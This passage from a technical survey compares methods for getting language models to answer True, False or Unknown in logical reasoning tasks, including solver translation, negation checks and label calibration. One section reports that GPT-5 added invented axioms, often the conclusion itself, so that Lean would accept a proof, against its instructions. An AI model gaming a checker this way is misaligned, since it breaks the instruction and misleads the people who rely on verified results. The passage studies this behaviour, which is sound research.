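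Asking for the proof in backward order did not work as well as using the program. When the team used an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with examples written from the goal back to the facts, accuracy on the three-way items was lower than with forward examples, and the proofs were much worse.

Newer models miss fewer steps, but the problem has not gone away, as the false Unknowns on ProverQA in *Prove What You Can* showed.

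### LINC: the model translates and a solver reasons

A separate program can also do all of the inference. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model to translate each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, then passes the formulas to Prover9, a theorem prover. The prover returns True, False or Uncertain, or an error if a formula has invalid syntax. *LINC* samples ten translations of each problem, discards those with errors and takes the most common answer.

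Translating the problems into logic worked almost perfectly on ProofWriter, whose short, templated sentences are easy to translate. GPT-4 reached 98.3% accuracy and GPT-3.5 reached 96.4%, although GPT-3.5 had done no better than guessing with chain of thought on proofs of two or more steps. Proof length hardly affected accuracy once the formulas were correct.

On FOLIO, whose sentences are more varied, the gain depended on the model. The team removed 22 flawed validation items and used the other 182. Compared with the best method without a solver, LINC raised accuracy from 41.8% to 56.0% for StarCoder+, the smallest model in the test, and from 54.9% to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did not benefit. Its accuracy was 72.5% with LINC and 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58), but the two methods made very different errors. The last two columns below are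 approximate because they are derived from the reported precision, recall and overall accuracy.

| Method | Share answered Uncertain | Precision on True and False | Recall on True and False | Unknown recall | False-Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 41% | 81% | 75% | 76% | 21% |
| LINC | 57% | 93% | 60% | 95% | 36% |

Overall accuracy doesn't show these changes because LINC's gain in correct Unknowns and its loss of correct verdicts nearly cancel out. The criterion moved towards Unknown, from about 0 to −0.6. Sensitivity also rose, from a d′ of about 1.5 to 2.0, but with only about 66 Unknown items, that increase could be due to chance.

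Olausson and colleagues trace the extra Unknowns to information lost in translation. In one example, GPT-4 translated "Nazi German politician" as a single property, so the solver could not derive that the man was German. In another, GPT-3.5 wrote "FourSides" in one formula and "FourSided" in the next, and the solver treated them as unrelated. These errors have the same effect as FLD's generator deliberately deleting a fact to create an Unknown item. The translations seldom added false information, so True and False answers were usually right.

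Such an Unknown can be logically correct. One story includes the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the premise that Harry read a book. GPT-4's formulas left out that Harry is a person, so the solver returned Uncertain. The text never states this either, so Uncertain was correct for the premises as written, but FOLIO's label depends on readers inferring that Harry is a person.

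The exponent in pᵏ therefore counts the premises a proof uses rather than its steps. If each needed premise survives translation 95% of the time and the proof uses five of them, the solver will miss about 23% of proofs, however good it is at reasoning. Voting over ten translations helps when the samples lose different information, but if most of them lose the same premise, the result is Uncertain.

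Chain of thought made some errors that the solver avoids. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the premises gave no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and concluded that the statement was false, which applies the closed-world rule to an open-world task. Of the 74 items that at least one method got wrong, both got only 21 wrong, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. Running both methods and examining the items on which they disagree would therefore catch most errors, though it would still require a way to decide which method is right.

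### What to do when a formula fails

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, built a similar system, but theirs used the model's chain-of-thought answer when the solver could not run the formulas. With GPT-4, its accuracy was 78.9% on FOLIO and 79.7% on ProofWriter, compared with 70.6% and 68.1% for chain of thought alone.

GPT-4's formulas ran on 79.9% of FOLIO items, and the solver's answer was right on 80.4% of those. For the remaining fifth or so, the system fell back on ordinary written reasoning, and the overall score implies that about 73% of those answers were right. Any Unknown among them did not come from a solver.

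The choice of fallback can considerably change how often a system answers Unknown. A simpler system might answer Unknown whenever a formula failed to run. If formulas failed equally often for all three labels, that rule alone would wrongly label a fifth of FOLIO's True and False items Unknown. It would also get a fifth of the Unknown items right without analysing them, which would look like good judgement if a study reported only Unknown recall.

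Pan and colleagues also tried sending the solver's error messages back to the model for correction. The share of FOLIO translations that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those that ran stayed at about 80%. Error messages identify faulty notation but not lost meaning, so a translation that has dropped a premise runs normally and produces Unknown without warning. On ProofWriter, 99% of GPT-4's formulas ran, yet about a fifth of the answers were wrong.

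A full theorem prover also finds proofs that LAMBADA's one-way use of rules would miss. In a FOLIO example from the paper, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show and downloads every show she binge-watches, but she does not download "Black Mirror". The statement to evaluate is that "Black Mirror", a Netflix show, is popular. None of the rules has popularity as its conclusion, so backward chaining would stop and return Unknown. Prover9 can derive that the show is not popular, because Karen would have downloaded it if it were, and the system correctly answered False.

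### Checked proofs and invented premises

Newer models can write both the translation and the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. The model had to translate the premises into axioms and prove the conclusion or its negation. If it could prove neither, it answered Uncertain. Lean guarantees that a proven statement follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English premises.

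In the single-pass version, the model wrote everything at once, guided by one solved example for each label. In the two-stage version, it first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. It then received a second prompt to write the proof without changing them. The rates below are calculated from the study's results on 203 FOLIO items, pooled over three runs, and cover only the outputs that Lean accepted.

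| Model | Method | Unknown recall | False-Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Single pass | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Two stages | 51% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Single pass | 94% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Two stages | 72% | 16% |

In a single pass, both models distinguished Unknown items well (d′ of about 2.5). Splitting the work barely reduced false Unknowns and led the models to produce invalid proofs of many conclusions that the premises leave open. GPT-5's d′ fell to about 1.2.

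The wording of the second prompt may be largely responsible. Its instructions were to replace a placeholder with a valid proof, and its only example was a successful proof. It allowed Uncertain as a final answer, but the instructions implied that a proof existed, much as Ma and Miyao's prompt implied that counterexamples existed. The single-pass prompt explained when to answer Uncertain and showed an example, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the work.

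GPT-5 often invented premises when it had to produce a proof. Across FOLIO and a second dataset, it added axioms in the second stage in 107 of about 900 runs, despite the instruction not to change them. In more than half of those cases, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It did so more often after earlier attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at that stage, and its errors came from the first translation.

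One FOLIO item shows both behaviours. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The correct label is True, but the proof needs an unstated link between medals won in a place and medals won at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the proof trivial, and answered True. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but GPT-5 then rejected the axiom as illegitimate and answered Uncertain.

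Pressure to reach a verdict caused far fewer errors on Unknown items in a single pass than in the two-stage version. In one single-pass condition, the model was told in separate runs to prove the conclusion true or to prove it false, and to report failure if it couldn't. GPT-5 then produced a proof on about 5% of its attempts at Unknown items, compared with 6% when it chose its own answer. The rate rose to about 9% when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a reported failure. The rate in the two-stage version was about 49%.

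Some of the proofs counted as wrong may be correct. Another model rated the translation as faithful in 95 of 124 single-pass cases where a checked proof contradicted the label. If a translation is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, so either the label is wrong or the premises contradict one another. The study confirmed such faults in eight FOLIO items. But the judging model also rated some incorrect translations as faithful, including one that changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores.

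An Unknown from this method has much weaker support than a True or a False. Lean checks the proof behind a True or False, but an Uncertain rests only on the model's statement that it found no proof. Every item in the second dataset, Multi-LogiEval, has a definite answer, yet both models answered Uncertain in about 27% of the outputs that Lean accepted. Programs called model finders can search automatically for the two situations that would justify an Unknown, but they too can only test the formulas they receive.

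### Formal notation without a solver

Olausson and colleagues had models write formulas, which remove the ambiguity of English, and then choose the label themselves, but this did not help. On FOLIO, StarCoder+ did no better this way than always answering Uncertain, although it had gained 14 points when Prover9 processed its formulas.

Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, gave models problems already in formal notation. They converted FOLIO into several notations, including CLIF, which writes logic partly in words, as in "forall x (has(x, flu) implies has(x, influenza))". They tested some models by prompting alone and others after fine-tuning, so the two sets of results measure different things.

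The prompted models had 2 to 4 billion parameters and received the grammar of the notation with each problem. The study used a single F1 score for all three labels, so we can't tell from the results whether a notation changed how the models used Unknown. Most scores were also too low to support a ranking. On FOLIO, Gemma 2 scored 0.22 with plain English, 0.27 with CLIF and 0.21 with standard first-order logic, whereas random guessing would score about 0.33. Llama 3.2 scored below 0.05 with several notations on a related dataset. Even a model that gave every item the same label would score higher, so many of Llama 3.2's replies probably contained no usable answer.

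Adding a description of the argument type and an example raised Gemma's score on FOLIO to 0.31 with English but lowered it to 0.14 with first-order logic. The description and example were added together, so their effects can't be separated.

Abi Akl and colleagues report results for individual labels only for Flan-T5, an older model that they fine-tuned on 800 FOLIO items. Combining English with CLIF gave the highest accuracy on Unknown items at both model sizes, though elsewhere they report a tie between the combination and English alone for the larger model. They call the combination more conservative and suggest that it could reduce invented answers. However, when the larger model got an Unknown item wrong, it was more likely to answer False with the combination than with English alone. English alone also gave the larger model its best overall score. Because these models learned the notation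 from hundreds of labelled problems, the results don't show what would happen if someone only put the notation in a prompt.

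## Asking separately about the conclusion and its negation

A theorem prover decides a three-way item by trying to prove the conclusion and then its negation. A prompt can give a language model the same two tasks, and a program can then check the answers against each other.

### Two questions, four outcomes

Negation swaps True and False and leaves Unknown unchanged. If the premises are consistent, the correct labels for H and ¬H are therefore True and False, False and True, or Unknown for both. If a model gives any other pair, such as True for both, at least one of its answers is wrong.

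Two yes/no questions are enough to produce all three labels: "Do the premises entail H?" and "Do the premises entail ¬H?"

| Entail H? | Entail ¬H? | Label | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | Ana is vaccinated |
| No | Yes | False | Ana is not vaccinated |
| No | No | Unknown | Ben is vaccinated |
| Yes | Yes | None of the three | The premises conflict, or one answer is wrong |

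The prompt has to mention entailment. If it were just "Is Ben vaccinated?", a "no" could mean either that he is unvaccinated or that the premises don't establish that he is vaccinated.

As when PaLM 2 judged conclusions one at a time, the model never has to write "Unknown", so a tendency to avoid that answer can't affect the result. But a model that fails to apply the rule about nurses will answer "no" to both questions about Ana, and the program will wrongly record Unknown.

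Suppose that a model overlooks an existing proof 20% of the time and accepts a nonexistent one 10% of the time, independently for each question:

| Answers | Determinate item | Unknown item |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only to the correct side | 72% | – |
| "Yes" only to a wrong side | 2% | 18% |
| "No" to both | 18% | 81% |
| "Yes" to both | 8% | 1% |

If the program treats two yeses as Unknown, Unknown recall is 82% and the false-Unknown rate is 26%. Under these assumptions, two yeses are eight times as likely on a determinate item as on an Unknown item, so Unknown is usually the wrong answer. Asking the model to compare its two proofs would make more sense.

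### When both answers are yes

If the premises contradict one another, "yes" is the correct answer to both questions, and a program should then report the contradiction. *Aristotle* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fourth label, "self-contradictory", for statements that it can both prove and disprove. In this system, a language model translates the problem into logic and carries out the inference steps, while a program selects which formulas to combine.

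The system assumes the conclusion H and looks for a contradiction, then does the same for ¬H. For "Ana is vaccinated", assuming that she is not vaccinated implies that she is not a nurse, which contradicts a premise, so the premises entail the conclusion. Assuming that she is vaccinated causes no contradiction, so the answer is True. For Ben, neither assumption causes a contradiction, so the answer is Unknown. This method also settles "Cara is a nurse", which forward chaining does not settle.

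With GPT-4o, Aristotle reached 88.5% accuracy on ProofWriter and 70.7% on LogicNLI, a harder generated dataset, compared with 77.2% and 61.0% for chain of thought. Xu and colleagues attribute the largest group of remaining errors to contradictions that come mainly from flaws in the datasets. Other errors arose because the search reached its step limit, which the system counts as finding no contradiction. If that happens on the side that has a proof, the system wrongly answers Unknown.

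Checking both sides would also have exposed the 41 wrong labels in *Prove What You Can* that came from contradictory formulas.

Language models can answer "yes" to both questions even when nothing is wrong with the item. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) asked six models to verify each factual claim and, in a separate prompt, to refute it. The claims came from two sets of 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them correct. The models both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, and did neither for 11% to 20%.

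The pattern depended on the model family. On one of the two sets, with a step-by-step prompt, GPT models averaged 59.0% for "both" and 0.1% for "neither", while Claude models averaged 19.6% and 30.4%. A "both" result suggests that the model accepts weak arguments, and a "neither" result suggests that it finds no arguments. A program that combined the two results into Unknown would hide this difference.

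Treating both outcomes as abstentions raised the average F1 score by about 6 points over asking once whether the claim was true. But the models then answered only about 54% of the claims and used roughly twice as many tokens. The comparison also favours the two-question method, because its score covers only the claims the models answered, while the single-question score covers all of them. Every claim was either true or false, so each abstention would count as an incorrect "Unknown" in a three-way test. However, these questions tested the models' own knowledge, and a model may apply a stricter standard to a proof from stated premises.

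### Testing both assumptions in one prompt

Putting both checks into one prompt takes fewer calls. The template in *Large Language Models as an Indirect Reasoner* (2024) has the model take the negation of the conclusion, assume it true and then false, and look for a contradiction each time. If an assumption leads to a contradiction, it is false; otherwise it remains undetermined. The last rule matters because a model could easily treat an assumption as proved when it leads to no contradiction. For example, assuming that Ben is vaccinated leads to no contradiction, but this doesn't prove that he is, because assuming that he isn't leads to none either.

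*Hypothesis Testing Prompting Improves Deductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a similar idea with GPT-3.5-Turbo, using a solved example that assumes the conclusion is true and then assumes it is false. On ProofWriter, Unknown recall rose from about 30% with ordinary chain of thought to as much as 65%. The study doesn't report how often the model wrongly answered Unknown. If a third of the items were Unknown, a 35-point gain in recall alone would add almost 12 points to overall accuracy. The paper reports only that overall accuracy rose by more than 4 points at every proof length, so accuracy on True and False items may have fallen.

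This kind of reasoning is marked wrong on the six mislabelled ProofWriter items that Raza and Milic-Frayling found. In one, Bob can't be green because that would contradict the fact that he is not nice, but the official label is Unknown.

### CGD-PD step by step

The most detailed test of the negation constraint comes from Huang and colleagues, who call their method Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation (CGD-PD). A program sends the model between two and six prompts per item:

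1. **Ask for both labels.** The model labels H as True, False or Unknown, then labels ¬H in a separate call. If one label is True and the other False, the program returns the label for H.
2. **Re-examine each Unknown.** A new prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was Unknown and asks it to apply the definitions again. If it still answers Unknown, it has to name the missing premise and, if possible, quote the passage that shows the gap.
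3. **Use a single verdict.** If only one side now has a verdict, the program uses it for both. False for ¬H, for example, becomes True for H.
4. **Ask two yes/no questions.** If both sides are still Unknown, the model judges whether the premises entail H and whether they entail ¬H. One "yes" and one "no" produce a verdict. Two noes or two yeses leave the answer as Unknown.
5. **Settle conflicts.** If the model has given the same verdict to H and ¬H, another prompt shows it both labels and asks for a final decision.

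For "Ana is vaccinated", the model might first answer Unknown but correctly label "Ana is not vaccinated" False. If the model still answers Unknown after re-examination, step 3 still gives True.

Step 3 also creates a risk for Ben. The program keeps Unknown only if the model answers Unknown on both sides, so one invented verdict produces a wrong answer. If a model correctly answers Unknown 80% of the time on each side, independently, both answers will be Unknown only 64% of the time. Re-examination can lower that share further, because the program rechecks Unknowns but never a lone verdict.

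Asking for a missing premise is a weak safeguard. A model that has overlooked the proof about Ana can truthfully reply that no premise directly states that she is vaccinated. The prompt's output format also puts the label before the missing premise, so a model that follows it chooses the label before explaining it.

### Results on FOLIO

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 204 FOLIO validation items in formal notation, with no written reasoning. Of these, 135 were determinate and 69 were Unknown. The sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) below are calculated from the reported rates.

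| Model | Method | Accuracy | False-Unknown rate | Unknown recall | d′ | c | Calls per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Single query | 63.7% | 41.5% | 88.4% | 1.41 | −0.49 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | CGD-PD | 68.1% | 36.3% | 88.4% | 1.55 | −0.42 | 4.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single query | 42.2% | 72.6% | 81.2% | 0.28 | −0.74 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CGD-PD | 49.0% | 53.3% | 69.6% | 0.43 | −0.30 | 4.91 |

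GPT-5.2 got nine more determinate items right and no fewer Unknown items. Claude got 22 more determinate items right but eight fewer Unknown items. On a test with more than about 58% Unknown items, the same rates of gain and loss would have lowered Claude's accuracy.

Sensitivity (d′) rose slightly in both models, but the evidence for better judgement is weak. If GPT-5.2 had changed only its threshold for answering Unknown, its recall at the new false-Unknown rate would have been about 85.5%, two items below the actual result. For Claude the difference is about four items. Each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2, which is larger than either gain. The clearest change in Claude was that it answered Unknown less readily, and even with CGD-PD it barely distinguished Unknown items from determinate ones.

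The gains in accuracy are better supported. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.5 to 7.4 points for GPT-5.2 and 3.4 to 10.3 points for Claude. These intervals treat conclusions from the same story as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

### Which steps made the difference

The study doesn't report how many answers each step changed, but the number of calls is strong evidence of how rarely the yes/no questions settled an item. An item uses all six calls only if it reaches those questions, and a final Unknown is possible only after them. GPT-5.2 used six calls on 54% of items and gave a final Unknown on 53.9%, so the yes/no questions can have produced a verdict other than Unknown on at most one item. For Claude, the figures are 61% and 58.8%, a difference of about four or five items.

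The yes/no questions therefore made up about a quarter of all the calls and changed very little. A model that fails to find a proof under the three-way prompt will probably answer "no" when asked whether one exists. Most of the benefit must have come from asking about the negation, re-examining Unknowns or settling conflicts.

Extra calls alone were not enough to raise accuracy. On 500 training items, an earlier three-call version left GPT-5.2's accuracy at 63.2% and made it answer Unknown slightly more often. Another three-call version that combined the answers by a different rule reached 65.4%, and the final method reached 68.2%. Huang and colleagues used these items while developing the method, so the validation results are the fairer test.

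Some of the improvement may also come from variation between runs. In one printed example, the conclusion is that the Picuris Mountains are in Texas, and the correct label is Unknown. GPT-5.2 answered False to the single query. CGD-PD starts with the same query, but this time the model answered Unknown, and CGD-PD returned Unknown after the model then answered no twice. If the model had answered False to the first query again, no later step could have changed the answer to Unknown.

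The other printed example has the same problem. The single query labelled "The Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico" True, but the first query in CGD-PD labelled it Unknown. The model then labelled the negation True, so the program correctly returned False. If the first label had been True again, the two labels would have conflicted and the outcome would have depended on step 5. Only 15 of GPT-5.2's 204 answers changed between the methods, so a few such differences could matter. Reusing the single query's answers as the first step of CGD-PD would remove the problem.

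The study also did not compare CGD-PD with asking the original question four or five times and taking the most common answer, which would use about the same amount of compute. Repetition should reduce random errors but would not help if the model consistently answered Unknown. Asking about the negation might help in that case because it presents the problem differently.

Both models are now well behind the strongest ones, and the prompts didn't let them write out their reasoning. In *QMFOL*, built-in reasoning raised GPT-5.4's d′ far more than CGD-PD raised GPT-5.2's, though the two were tested on different items. A model that already reasons well might gain little from the extra queries.

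Negation was easy in formal notation because the program only had to put "NOT:" before the formula. It is harder in ordinary English. Suppose the premises are that Ana is a vaccinated nurse and Eve is an unvaccinated nurse. "Every nurse is vaccinated" is then False. But if a program negates it as "Every nurse is unvaccinated", the premises entail neither sentence, and the program wrongly answers Unknown. The correct negation is "Not every nurse is vaccinated".

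### Telling the model to avoid Unknown

The prompts for all the three-way queries already instructed the model to answer Unknown only when the premises prove neither the conclusion nor its negation, and not to use it to express doubt about its own reasoning. Even so, in the single-query test GPT-5.2 answered Unknown on 57.4% of items and Claude on 75.5%, although Unknown was correct for only 33.8%.

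Huang and colleagues tried penalising Unknown answers in the prompt during development. This did not consistently reduce their use, and sometimes caused errors on items whose correct answer was Unknown. They give no separate figures for these trials, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

An instruction of this kind can work only if the model can distinguish a failed search from a gap in the premises. In tests by Ling and colleagues, when models wrongly answered Unknown, they nearly always described the question as objectively unanswerable. A model that makes this mistake can follow the instruction exactly and still answer Unknown. Stronger pressure to avoid Unknown may make it guess, both on items where Unknown is correct and on items with a definite answer.

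CGD-PD's re-examination step applies the pressure more selectively, because it gives the extra prompt only for items already labelled Unknown. But many of those labels are correct. In the single-query test, 56 of the 154 items that Claude labelled Unknown were in fact Unknown. The model needs some evidence about which labels to change, and the label for the negation provides it only when the model judges the negation more accurately than the original conclusion.

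### NAND: combining the scores

An earlier method uses the model's probabilities for the labels instead of its final answers. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods*, found that the word "not" strongly affected the answers of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in a missing word. On simple two-label items, RoBERTa labelled 64.6% of statements containing "not" as contradictions, although only 48.8% were. It was biased towards entailment for statements without the word.

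Their method, NAND, gives the model both the statement and its negation, then adds the probabilities of matching labels:

- True: P(True | H) + P(False | ¬H)
- False: P(False | H) + P(True | ¬H)
- Unknown: P(Unknown | H) + P(Unknown | ¬H) + γ

The label with the highest total is the answer. The correction γ is a fixed amount added to Unknown on every item to offset the advantage that the presence or absence of "not" gives the other two labels. Li and colleagues estimate the average size of this advantage for statements with and without "not", subtract two standard deviations from each average and use the smaller result. This gives a γ of 0.170 for BERT and 0.062 for RoBERTa.

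They tested three rounded values instead of these estimates. The table shows overall accuracy. The ProofWriter results are for the set that includes proofs of up to five steps.

| Model and dataset | Original prompt | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ProofWriter | 54.1% | 57.8% | 61.2% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa, ProofWriter | 55.7% | 70.7% | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| BERT, LogicNLI | 52.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% | 57.9% |
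| RoBERTa, LogicNLI | 56.5% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 61.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is highest when γ is close to the estimate. Three of the four rows fit this conclusion, but BERT did better on LogicNLI with γ at 0.1 than at 0.2, even though 0.2 is closer to the estimate of 0.170.

The study reports no results for individual labels after the correction. But under the formula, with the same model and prompt, raising γ can only turn True and False answers into Unknowns, so Unknown recall and the false-Unknown rate can rise but not fall. If a third of the ProofWriter items were Unknown, BERT's gain of 11.3 points between γ = 0 and γ = 0.2 required recall to rise by at least 34 points. On the same assumption, RoBERTa's loss of 5.3 points between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 means that at least 8% of True and False items changed from correct answers to Unknown. These estimates are rough because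 the study reports the best of several prompts, and the best prompt may differ between columns.

The study's explanation of why adding the probabilities helps is also flawed. If a model wrongly favours True for "Bob is green" and False for "Bob is not green", both errors support True for the original statement, so adding them reinforces the bias instead of cancelling it. The improvement at γ = 0 must have another cause, perhaps that two imperfect estimates contain more information than one.

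This limitation applies to any method that relies on consistency under negation. Without using the premises, a model could label every statement containing "not" False and every other statement True. Its answers would satisfy the negation constraint, and CGD-PD would accept every pair at the first step.

### Correcting label preferences afterwards

A program can also correct a model's bias toward certain labels without asking about the negation. The model assigns a probability to each label, and the program adjusts these probabilities before choosing an answer.

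Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average each label's log-probability over a small set of solved items with equal numbers of every label. They then subtract that average from the label's score on each new item:

corrected score = log P(label | item) − average log P(label)

If a model gives Unknown a high probability whatever the premises contain, its average is high, so the correction makes Unknown harder to choose. The correction makes Unknown easier to choose for a model that rarely uses it. About 100 solved items were enough for stable results.

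On SNLI and MNLI, two inference datasets with three labels, the 12 open-weight models generally favoured entailment over neutral, the label that corresponds to Unknown. The results for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B show how much the correction helped. Mismatch is again the share of answers that would have to change to even out the labels.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before → after | Mismatch before → after |
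|---|---|---|
| Base, SNLI | 49.0% → 54.4% | 33.3% → 11.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, SNLI | 53.4% → 57.1% | 30.5% → 10.1% |
| Base, MNLI | 49.2% → 59.1% | 33.1% → 11.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, MNLI | 59.7% → 64.4% | 22.1% → 11.7% |

Like γ, the correction adds or subtracts the same amount on every item, so it moves the thresholds between labels without adding evidence about any item. It can therefore make the label frequencies more even without making the model better at recognising Unknown items. Bhatt and Ivanova don't report Unknown recall or the false-Unknown rate.

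The corrections also have to be recalculated for each model, prompt and dataset. A correction taken from another model or another prompt kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in mismatch in only 10.4% of cases. A correction from another dataset did so in 21.9% of cases.

Other methods estimate the preference without solved items, but their assumptions can fail when Unknown is a possible answer. Contextual calibration measures the model's preference on an input with no content, such as "N/A". Unknown is normally the right answer when there are no premises, so the method could penalise that label even though the model was right to prefer it. Batch calibration averages the model's label scores over the test items. If the answer to most of those items is Unknown, the average for that label should be high, and subtracting it could make correct answers wrong.

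*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing the probabilities a model gives each answer on the full input with those it gives on the premise alone and the hypothesis alone. This addresses a real problem, since on one two-label dataset more than 90% of a model's wrong answers matched the answer it gave when it saw only the hypothesis. The method improved accuracy on all 13 inference datasets for each of three small models. But a good three-way reasoner should usually answer Unknown when the premises are missing, and dividing by the probability of that answer would lower Unknown's score even when the full premises also leave the question open.
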